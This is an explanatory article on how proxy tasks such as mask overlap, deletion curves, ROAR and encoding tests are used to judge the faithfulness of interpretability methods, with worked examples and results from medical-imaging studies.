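# Proxy tasks as tests of interpretability methods, and how they fail

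## What interpretability methods claim and how proxy tasks test them

Interpretability is machine learning research on what goes on inside trained neural networks. An interpretability method produces a description of what a network relies on, represents or computes. The description might be a coloured map over an image or a list of labelled concepts. For most networks, nobody knows the correct description in advance, so researchers can't mark a method's output right or wrong. Instead, they use proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks where they take success as evidence for something they can't measure directly. In interpretability, this is usually that the description is true of the network.

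Suppose a classifier sorts magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) slices of the brain by tumour type, and a saliency map scores each pixel by how much it mattered to the classifier's answer. The classifier may be using something other than the tumour even if the high scores trace the tumour's shape, but a radiologist who sees the map will probably conclude that it uses the tumour, and a test that compares the map with a hand-drawn outline will score the map highly. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, reached high accuracy on a popular public collection of slices with no information about the tumour itself. They think the way radiologists selected the slices revealed the diagnosis.

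In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026), Duong, Maswita and colleagues took slices from the same collection and painted over each tumour with the median brightness of the head. The accuracy of one of their classifiers fell only from 85.6% to 83.0%. In saliency maps from the same study, the tumour's share of the total score was typically 2.2 to 4.3 times its share of the picture. These results show how easily a classifier could ignore a tumour that its map outlines. They don't prove that any one classifier did so, because the maps and the painting test come from different networks, and a painted-over patch still reveals the tumour's position, size and shape. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues found in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) that training can even make a map concentrate more on the tumour with no consistent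 gain in tests of what the classifier relies on.

### The methods and the claims behind them

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, called an activation. The network's weights, learned during training, determine how it computes each activation from the previous one. Anyone with full access to the network can read all these numbers, but they aren't labeled with what they represent.

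A saliency map scores each part of a model's input, such as the pixels of an image or the tokens (words and pieces of words) of a text. In the simplest version, a pixel's score is a gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if the pixel changed very slightly. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) follows this version through its later refinements. The claim is that the high-scoring pixels or tokens mattered to this particular output. That goes somewhat beyond the calculation, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know what would happen if the pixel or token were removed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI developer Guide Labs, makes this point.

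A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the property can be decoded from the activations. But a network can ignore a property that a probe predicts perfectly, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the property, which is often what researchers want to conclude.

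In steering, a researcher adds a vector to an activation and observes how the output changes. If the vector makes a language model's replies more flattering, the researcher may be tempted to conclude that it represents flattery inside the network.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. Much of the evidence for circuits comes from ablation and patching. In ablation, researchers replace some of the network's activations with zeros, an average, or values from another input. In patching, they copy activations from one run of the network into another to see what changes.

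A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that learns to rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to label each direction with a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The claim is that the directions in the dictionary are the units in which the network computes. But the SAE only learns to reproduce the activations of an already trained network, and a direction can help it do that without playing any part in the network's computation.

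These claims range in strength from "the information is present" to "this is the mechanism", and it's easy to slide from one to another. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that intervening to change a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism that produces it. They also complain that researchers often validate methods by intuitive plausibility.

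### Faithfulness, plausibility, usefulness and accuracy

Faithfulness is the degree to which a description matches what the network relies on or computes. Plausibility is how convincing the description looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers keep conflating the two. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce sentences that people find convincing, but nothing guarantees that those sentences match how the model reached its decision. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and believes that the model used that reason. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

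An explanation can also be useful without accurately describing what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to help a user decide whether to trust a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon judge answers better with the highlights than without them, because they would trust the answers whose highlights looked more sensible. But the highlights would always be a false account of what the model relied on.

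A network's accuracy doesn't determine whether a saliency map of it is faithful. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared saliency maps for a three-class breast MRI classifier that got only 57% of its test scans right. They could still ask which maps were faithful, because faithfulness depends on how the network works and not on how well it does the task. A faithful map of a bad classifier shows the classifier's bad reasons, and a faithful map of any network may be of no use to a doctor if the network relies on an irrelevant feature of the scans.

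*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammogram classifiers, tests separately whether a saliency map marks the pixels the classifier uses and whether the classifier uses the lesion. For the first test, the researchers remove pixels in order of saliency and compare the effects on the output. The second test doesn't involve the map. They fill in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, record how far the classifier's score drops, and subtract the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. A map could therefore be faithful even if the classifier showed no reliance on the lesion, but it would have to mark other parts of the image.

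Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures a related gap using data on medical insurance costs. A neural network predicted the costs with an R² of 0.87 (R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for). Eshbaugh then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the real costs with an R² of only 0.67, worse than the 0.78 of a linear formula fitted directly to the data. A simple formula can therefore match a network's predictions closely but predict the real data much less accurately than the network does. Even a close match in outputs doesn't show how the network produces them.

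Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation loses information by simplifying, and a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They want graded criteria for judging whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

Madsen and colleagues offer a definition along these lines, with two conditions that they call agreement and validity. It starts from a set of interventions, meaning alterations to the input or the activations such as masking one token, and a tolerance ξ. Agreement holds if the description correctly predicts the effect of each intervention, to within the tolerance:

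|observed change in output − predicted change in output| ≤ ξ

In a hypothetical example, a saliency map attributes 2.0 points of a model's score for its answer to one word. When a researcher masks the word, the score drops by 1.8. The error is 0.2, so the map passes at a tolerance of 0.5 and fails at 0.1. The test is valid only if training covered states like those in the altered runs. If masked words never occurred in training, the network is extrapolating, and its output on a masked sentence may be poor evidence of the word's normal role.

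On this definition, faithfulness is relative to the chosen interventions and tolerance. A description might be faithful for masking words and unfaithful for edits to activations. The validity condition is demanding because ordinary training usually doesn't cover the blanked-out inputs that many tests rely on. (Guide Labs trains its own model to meet the conditions, so it has a stake in how strict they are.) Correct predictions don't guarantee a correct label. Madsen and colleagues describe an internal variable labeled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. Every prediction about the effects of changing it could be correct while the label stayed incomplete, so they list label accuracy as a separate requirement.

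### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can't easily score a method for faithfulness on an ordinary trained network, because nobody has a correct description of the network to compare the method's explanation with. Developers choose the architecture, data and training objective, and training then adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The objective doesn't reward internal steps that a person could name, and training leaves no record of what the steps mean. Researchers also can't infer the steps from behaviour alone, since two networks with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, as Barez and colleagues point out.

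People can't write the correct explanations by hand. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the network well enough to judge an explanation of it, they wouldn't need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can collect correct explanations as training labels. Annotators can outline a tumour or mark the words in a film review that express an opinion, but these labels describe the scan and the review rather than how the network used them. A method that scores well against them matches human ideas of how the task ought to work, which is a form of plausibility. Plausibility is an especially poor guide when the network gets the answer wrong, and people want to understand those cases too.

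Researchers have long known that they lack a ground truth for checking explanations. The paper that introduced SmoothGrad, a saliency method from 2017, said there was "no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation" and judged its maps by eye. Chaszczewicz finds that earlier saliency methods were also judged by eye. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) concludes that existing measures of faithfulness for chains of thought, the reasoning that language models write out before answering, are only proxies because there is no ground truth for the model's underlying reasoning. One solution is to build a feature into the data or the network so that the right explanation is known, but a method that succeeds on planted features may not succeed on ordinary networks.

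### Evaluation with and without people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three levels of evaluation, which include proxy tasks. Application-grounded evaluation is the most realistic, because people do their actual work with the help of explanations. For instance, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher looks at whether the explanations help them catch errors. Human-grounded evaluation also involves people, but the task is simple enough for lay volunteers. A volunteer might see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation.

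Doshi-Velez and Kim thought formal proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question, though they allowed for exceptions, such as methods at an early stage. They left open which proxies suit which applications. To find out what makes an explanation good for a given job, they suggested that researchers use a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell. They admitted the table would be expensive to fill, since each cell needs an experiment in a real application.

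Their proxies stood in for how well an explanation serves people. Many later proxies stand in for faithfulness, which makes them harder to validate. If the aim is to help doctors, a trial with doctors can show whether a formal score tracks how much an explanation helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example shows that such a trial can't validate a proxy for faithfulness, because the false highlights would score well even in a perfectly realistic trial. Proxies for faithfulness therefore have to be validated in some way other than user testing.

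### From a good score to a faithful description

The reasoning behind a proxy test usually goes something like this: a faithful method would score well on this task, this method scores well, so it is probably faithful. That needs another premise, which is easy to leave out, namely that unfaithful methods seldom score well. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on it. Treat faithfulness for the moment as yes or no, with some threshold for "faithful enough", and treat the test as pass or fail. Then

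P(faithful | pass) = P(pass | faithful) × P(faithful) / P(pass)

where P(pass) counts every method that passes, faithful or not. The numbers that follow are illustrative; they don't come from any experiment. Suppose that before the test a method has a 0.30 chance of being faithful, and that faithful methods pass with probability 0.95. Out of 1,000 such methods, 300 are faithful and 285 of those pass. What a pass is worth then depends on the other 700.

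| | Unfaithful methods pass at 0.85 | Unfaithful methods pass at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful methods that pass | 285 | 285 |
| Unfaithful methods that pass | 595 | 70 |
| Chance that a passing method is faithful | about 0.32 | about 0.80 |

Passing the lax test raises the probability that a method is faithful only from 0.30 to 0.32. Even if all 300 faithful methods passed, the figure would be only 0.34. Failing the lax test is more informative, since 15 faithful methods fail against 105 unfaithful ones, and the probability drops to about one in eight. The test can therefore help screen out bad methods, even though passing it doesn't establish that a method is good. These probabilities also depend on how many methods are faithful to begin with. If only 5% were, a pass on the strict test would leave the probability at one in three.

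Nobody has a complete list of unfaithful methods, so researchers can't directly measure what share of them pass a proxy task. They can, however, make some unfaithful methods on purpose and see how they score. A control baseline is a version of a method or network with the supposed source of insight removed or randomized, tested on the same task. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* uses two. One is an image filter that subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one, which leaves the small spots that stand out from their surroundings. The filter involves no classifier, so if saliency maps show an effect no bigger than the filter's, the image alone may account for it. The other is a network with every learned weight replaced by a random number.

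Controls can also expose a weak version of a test. Poolpol and colleagues removed patches of a scan in order of saliency and tracked the classifier's confidence, with a lower score meaning a more faithful map. When they painted the patches black, the popular saliency method Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order of patches scored 0.355. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network's computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512. Grad-CAM's score was similar in both versions, so the random order was needed to show that the first version barely distinguished Grad-CAM from chance.

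If a control scores nearly as well as the real method, the real method's score is poor evidence of faithfulness. A low control score is encouraging, but it rules out only one way of passing without describing the network. For example, a filter that picks out bright spots would probably beat a random order on many tests, even though it contains no information about any classifier. So it makes sense to run several controls, each with a different source of information removed. Even then, the controls' pass rate is only a rough guide to how often the unfaithful methods that researchers actually propose would pass, because researchers have usually put much more work into making those methods' output look right.

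## Saliency maps scored by segmentation and by deletion

Researchers mostly score saliency maps either by comparing the map with an outline that a person drew around the object in the picture, which tests localization, or by removing the highest-scoring pixels and recording how the network's output changes.

### Scoring a map against a mask

A localization test needs pictures with masks, in which annotators have marked every pixel that belongs to the object. A saliency map gives each pixel a number rather than a yes or no, so the researcher picks a threshold, often the map's own mean, and keeps the pixels above it. If B is the set of pixels kept and M is the set inside the mask, the intersection over union is

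IoU = |B ∩ M| / |B ∪ M|

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when the two sets match perfectly and 0 when they don't overlap. Benchmarks usually report mIoU, the mean of the object's IoU and the background's IoU.

Two other common scores don't need a threshold. The pointing game looks only at the highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if that pixel lies inside the object's mask or bounding box. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give its accuracy as

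hits / (hits + misses)

averaged over the categories of object. Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the mask:

RMA = (sum of scores inside M) / (sum of all scores)

Suppose a 10-by-10-pixel picture shows a horse covering 20 pixels and a photographer's watermark covering 4 others in a corner. The classifier labels it "horse" because of the watermark alone. A faithful map gives the watermark's pixels a score of 1 and all others 0. The map's mean score is 0.04, so the threshold keeps only those 4 pixels. An unfaithful map gives the horse's pixels a score of 1 and all others 0.

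| | Faithful map (watermark) | Unfaithful map (horse) |
|---|---|---|
| IoU with the horse | 0/24 = 0 | 20/20 = 1 |
| Pointing game | miss | hit |
| RMA | 0/4 = 0 | 20/20 = 1 |
| Pixels classified correctly | 76% | 100% |
| mIoU | 0.38 | 1 |

The faithful map gets the worst possible score on the first three measures, and the map of the horse gets a perfect score on all of them. Published figures for the other two measures can be misread. The faithful map classifies 76% of pixels correctly because most of the picture is background, and its mIoU is 0.38 because that is the average of the background's IoU, 0.76, and the object's, 0. A map can therefore have an mIoU of 0.38 without finding any of the object.

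Petsiuk and colleagues make a similar argument about a photo of a car on a road. If a classifier recognizes cars partly by the road, a faithful map will mark the road and score lower on localization as a result. They call localization "merely a proxy for human explanation".

### Segmentation benchmarks in practice

Researchers still use these scores to validate new methods. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) used them to test a method for explaining vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and passes information between them through attention layers, which compute weights for how strongly each patch draws on the others. The method traces the network's score for one class back through the layers to the patches. On ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 photos from 445 categories, it reached an mIoU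 of 61.95%, compared with 55.42% for attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights across layers, and 40.82% for Grad-CAM.

Rollout beat Grad-CAM by almost 15 points even though it draws the same map whichever class the researcher asks about. Most photos in this set show one central object, so a map can score well by marking the object, even if it doesn't show why the network chose one class over another. The published comparison has no control, such as a map drawn from the image alone, so it's hard to know how much of the 61.95% depends on the network.

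Chefer and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether a saliency map should cover the whole object, which helps with later tasks and pleases human viewers, or only the few places that led the model to choose the label. Their stated goal was to do better on the benchmarks that the field accepts.

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) used the same photos in *ConceptAttention* to test maps from a diffusion transformer, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. Their method computes a vector for a word such as "dog" with the network's own text-processing weights, then scores each patch by how closely the patch's vector matches the word's. They describe segmentation as a natural way to assess the accuracy of such maps, and report an mIoU of 71.04%, against 61.95% for the method of Chefer and colleagues.

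The two maps come from different networks, though, and the classifier behind the lower-scoring map may use less of each object than the image generator does. In the same comparison, the attention maps of DINO score 69.44%, even though they don't depend on any class. A ranking like this is good evidence about which network's activations are most useful for segmentation, which was one of the questions Helbling and colleagues had, but it is weak evidence about which map best describes its network.

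They also used the benchmark to tune the method. They added a medium amount of noise to each photo because that gave the best segmentation, and one normalization step raised the mIoU from 64.95% to 71.04%. These choices make sense if the goal is good masks, but if the network used only part of the dog, a change that filled in the rest would raise the score and make the map less faithful.

A score's name can misdescribe what it measures. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that first scores a photo for concepts such as "horn" and then predicts the class from those scores. Under their definition of "locality faithfulness", the network should still rank a concept highest when it is given only the region that the concept's map marks. But for annotated photos, they measure locality faithfulness by the map's overlap with human-annotated masks. They also weight each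 overlap score by the classifier's accuracy, so a more accurate classifier could get a higher "faithfulness" score with the same maps.

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, use localization to compare two ways of training a network on photos of birds. They trained one vision transformer to name species and another to write captions, then fine-tuned both to name species. For each they measured the background fraction, the share of the map's total score that falls outside the bird:

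background fraction = (sum of scores on background pixels) / (sum of all scores)

The background fraction is 1 − RMA when the mask covers the bird. It was lower for the caption-trained network, and the paper concludes that this network relies less on the background. The measure shows only that a smaller share of its maps' score falls there. The paper also reports that the caption-trained network was more sensitive to masking the highest-scoring patches. This is evidence about the network, but it doesn't show whether the patches that mattered were on the bird or in the background.

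Localization scores are much more informative when researchers have separate evidence that the network uses the object. They may have built the images so that only certain pixels can predict the label, or filled in the object and seen the prediction collapse, as the mammogram audit tried to do with lesions. A map that misses an object the prediction depends on omits something important. Even then, perfect overlap isn't necessarily ideal, because the network may recognize a dog by its face, and a mask of the whole dog would penalize a map that marked only the face. If someone only wants to find objects, mask overlap measures that directly, and the map's faithfulness doesn't matter.

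### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test scores a saliency map without a human mask. The researcher removes pixels in order, starting with those the map scores highest, and plots the network's probability for its original answer against the share of pixels removed. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop early, so a small area under the curve counts as good. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. The probability should then rise early, so a large area counts as good.

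Some researchers report the area over the deletion curve instead. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, define this area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) as an average over images. For a single image it is

AOPC = [Σ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)) for k = 1 to L] / (L + 1)

where f(x₀) is the network's probability for its answer on the intact image, f(xₖ) is the probability after k removals, and L is the number of removals.

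In the example of the horse, suppose the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 while any of the watermark is left and 0.1 once all four pixels are gone. The researcher removes 20 pixels. With the faithful map, the first three removals change nothing, and after each of the remaining 17 the probability is 0.8 below its original value, so the AOPC is 13.6/21, or about 0.65. With the map of the horse, the researcher removes the whole horse and leaves the watermark, so the probability stays at 0.9 and the AOPC is 0. Deletion ranks the two maps correctly, whereas localization ranked them in the wrong order.

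The deletion test works only if removing a pixel does nothing except take away its information. But the researcher has to put something in the pixel's place, and the resulting image may be unlike anything in the network's training data. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may take an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. They used a blurred canvas for insertion to reduce the problem, but kept a plain fill for deletion because a good classifier can often guess what is behind a small blurred patch.

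Suppose the horse classifier was never trained on pictures with grey holes, and its probability for "horse" falls to 0.1 once any ten pixels are grey. When pixels are removed in the order given by the map of the horse, the probability is now 0.8 below its starting value after each removal from the tenth to the twentieth. The map's AOPC therefore rises from 0 to 8.8/21, or about 0.42, even though the classifier uses no part of the horse in the intact picture. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) gives this as the main flaw of deletion and insertion tests, because when the test images differ from the training images, researchers can't tell how much of the drop comes from the missing features.

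Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of fill matters. They trained a vision transformer on scans from a public set of 1,022 single-breast MRI samples, labeled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 samples for testing. They tested seven saliency methods, five of which are class-specific: they explain the score of one chosen class. For these five, they compared four ways of removing patches: filling them with black, with white or with the lowest intensity in each scan, and attention masking, which blocks a patch inside the network and so needs no fill. The black and white values were well outside the range of the test scans. The figures are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better.

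| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (L1 version) | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the other four methods came about as close to a random order as Grad-CAM did, within 0.01, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The likely reason is that patches so far outside the normal range disrupt the classifier wherever they are. With attention masking, every method beat the random order by about 0.1 or more. (The study gives a second figure for GMAR under attention masking, 0.445, which would put it behind HiResCAM but still ahead of random.)

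As Poolpol and colleagues conclude, the ranking depends on the method of removal, but the changes in order are small. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM lead in every column, and the gaps between them are well within the confidence intervals. The fill value has a much larger effect on whether the test can separate good methods from random ones.

Another comparison changed the ranking more. Two of the seven methods, last-layer attention and attention rollout, produce the same map for every class. To compare them fairly with the others, the researchers averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, the worst of any method, though still better than the random order's 0.512. Last-layer attention scored 0.407. So part of Grad-CAM's lead came from having a separate map for each class, and a ranking that mixes the two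 kinds of map partly measures that advantage.

Attention masking works only for transformers, and it doesn't fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. A network trained only on whole scans may behave oddly when patches are missing, even if no strange intensities replace them.

Chefer and colleagues also ran a deletion test, masking pixels from most to least relevant and measuring the network's accuracy. The six methods ranked in the same order as in the segmentation test. Their own method had the smallest area under the accuracy curve, 17.03%, and the older layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest, 41.94%. We would expect this agreement if the network mostly uses the objects in ImageNet photos. But large, compact regions may also match human segmentations better and disrupt the network more when masked, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

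Another version of the test keeps the high-scoring region and masks the rest. Average drop is how much probability the class loses, and average gain is how much it gains. Zhang and colleagues found that concept maps from one version of PCBM, an earlier model, had a better average drop than those from SL-CBM (0.62% against 3.65%) but a far worse average gain (0.67% against 13.36%). A map can get a tiny drop by marking almost the whole picture, because masking the rest then removes almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer average gain, since average drop fails to detect Fake-CAM, a deliberately uninformative method.

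### Retraining and hiding the gaps

An early fix was to train a new network on the altered images, so that the gaps would no longer be unfamiliar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) calls this RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. The researcher computes a map for every image, replaces a set share of the highest-scoring pixels, retrains the network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy means that the map found pixels that mattered. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels, so the test takes a lot of computation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) summarizes their results as showing that many gradient-based maps were often no better than random ones.

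Retraining changes what the test measures, because the new network may not use the same pixels as the old one. If the old network relies on the watermark, a faithful map will mark it for removal. With the watermark gone from every picture of a horse, the new network can learn to recognize the horse itself. Its accuracy then barely falls, and the map scores poorly even though it described the old network correctly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that when several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. *GANMEX* (2020), which applied ROAR to its own saliency method, makes the broader point that the test measures how well a map finds key features in the dataset more than how well it explains the particular network.

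The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the image's class. If a map traces a horse exactly and the researcher blanks out those pixels, the image has a horse-shaped hole. A retrained network can learn to recognize the horse from that shape, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted soon after ROAR appeared. Accuracy then stays high even though the horse's pixels are gone, so the test underrates the map.

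Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leak through the shape of the removed region strongly affected the results of such tests. Their replacement, Remove and Debias (ROAD), estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the edge of the gap harder to detect. It needs no retraining and uses up to 99% less computation. Because it tests the original network, it also avoids the problem of a retrained network switching from the watermark to the horse.

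Both repairs still seem to give some maps better scores for being blurry. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), a paper on a method called InputIBA, reports ROAR results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. For three established methods, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did slightly better than InputIBA. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM's smoothness was helping, and the gap closed when they smoothed InputIBA's maps. Smoothing can reduce noise in a map, but it adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. A method's rank on these tests may therefore depend partly on how blurry its maps are.

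### Explanations that encode the prediction

A related loophole affects methods that explain a prediction by selecting a few inputs. Researchers often test these methods by checking whether a second network can predict the label from the selected inputs alone. But the choice of inputs can reveal the label, whatever their values are.

Suppose the task is to recognize handwritten digits, and the first ten pixels of the top row are black in every image. A selector network classifies the digit from the whole image, then selects the first of these pixels for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on. A predictor network that receives only the position of the selected pixel can predict the digit correctly every time. The selection is useless as an explanation because a black pixel in the top row has nothing to do with any digit.

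Jethani and colleagues found something like this in practice with L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together. With one selected pixel per image, the predictor classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy. They also proved that, for certain methods of this kind, one selected feature is enough to predict the label when the full input determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes. If training also penalizes the number of selected features, the best solution selects at most one.

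To detect when a method's choice of pixels gives away the digit, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with pixels removed at random. The random choice carries no information about the digit, so the evaluator can learn only from the pixels' values. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X's selections fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random selections, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, also close to guessing.

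Retraining doesn't help here, because the new network can learn the code too. Two radiologists ranked the selections on 50 of the X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08 against 3.57 for L2X. This shows that its selections looked medically sensible, but doesn't test whether they encode the answer.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a precise definition. An explanation consists of the identity of the selected inputs and their values. It encodes the label if, once someone knows the values, learning that the explanation selected those inputs still tells them something about the label. In symbols, for some selection v that the explanation makes with values a,

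P(y | values = a, selection = v) ≠ P(y | values = a)

Their main example has three inputs, a, b and c, each a fair coin flip that gives 0 or 1. When c is 1, the label y matches a with probability 0.9. When c is 0, y matches b with probability 0.9. Now take an explanation that selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. If it selects a, the label matches a with probability 0.9. Someone who knew only the value of a, and not that the explanation had selected it, would expect a match with probability

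½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7

because half the time the label depends on b instead. The extra 0.2 comes from c, which the explanation uses but conceals. Jethani and colleagues give a medical parallel. A blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk of death. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out why the scan mattered.

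ROAR gives the concealing explanation its best possible score. After the researcher removes the selected input, c and the other coin flip reveal nothing about the label, so a retrained network can only guess. EVAL-X does better but can still prefer it. Puli and colleagues score each explanation by the average logarithm of the probability that its values give to the correct label, so that scores closer to zero are better. With natural logarithms, their formula gives these values:

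| Inputs the explanation selects | Does it encode? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| All three | No | −0.33 |
| a or b, depending on c | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, an explanation that hides nothing gets the best score when there is no limit on the number of inputs it may select. But people usually want short explanations, and if an explanation may select only one input, the one that conceals c scores best. Their alternative, STRIPE-X, penalizes an explanation for how much its selection reveals beyond the values of the selected inputs. They used it to find encoding in explanations that a language model wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

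These tests measure whether the selected inputs predict the true label, so on their own they test explanations of the data. To test an explanation of a network, researchers must replace the labels with the network's outputs. The same loophole remains, because a selection can reveal the network's output without showing what that output depended on.

### When the scores disagree

A score isn't much use if it changes with small details of the test, even when the test has no loophole. Tomsett and colleagues checked for this with statistics that psychologists use to assess questionnaires. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and scored four saliency methods on all 10,000 test images. As a control, they added an edge detector, which responds to outlines in the picture and doesn't use the classifier.

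They computed AOPC in two orders. If a map is faithful, removing the highest-scoring pixels first should change the output a lot, and removing the lowest-scoring pixels first should change it very little. But the two orders gave opposite rankings of the methods. The edge detector was among the best when the lowest-scoring pixels went first, but this reflected a property of the images. The detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little that the classifier needs.

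The top method also depended on the replacement colour. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels first, gradient × input came top with the average colour and SHAP came top with random colours.

They then asked whether different images gave the same ranking of methods, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. They also compared AOPC with another measure, which removes pixels one at a time and correlates each pixel's saliency with the change in output. Across images, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for a simple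 gradient method.

A low alpha makes the average score a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular patient or photo. An average over thousands of images can still be meaningful, since one method could be better on average while doing worse on many of them. The study covers one small classifier, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that such metrics can be unreliable rather than that they always are.

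Akter and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in a study of brain tumours that used both localization and deletion. They trained two versions of a classifier on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, one with ordinary training and one with an extra training term. The extra term rewarded the classifier when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped slice matched the original slice's map after the same flip or crop. Neither version used tumour masks in training. They averaged the results over five splits of the patients.

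| Measure | Better score | Ordinary training | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| RMA | Higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Area under insertion curve | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Area under deletion curve | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IROF (Iterative Removal of Features) works like deletion but removes whole regions of similar pixels, here about 70 per slice. The two localization scores and the insertion score improved, but the deletion score got worse and IROF stayed the same. The metrics also disagreed within individual tumour types. For meningiomas, insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90 while IROF rose from 0.44 to 0.53. For gliomas, insertion rose from 0.81 to 0.92 while IROF fell from 0.42 to 0.39.

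The gain in the pointing game was about twice the typical variation between patient splits, which was around 4 percentage points. The deletion score changed by 0.05, less than its variation of 0.07. So the evidence for better localization is reasonably good, but the faithfulness scores are compatible with no change. Akter and colleagues trained with only one random seed, which adds some uncertainty to both results.

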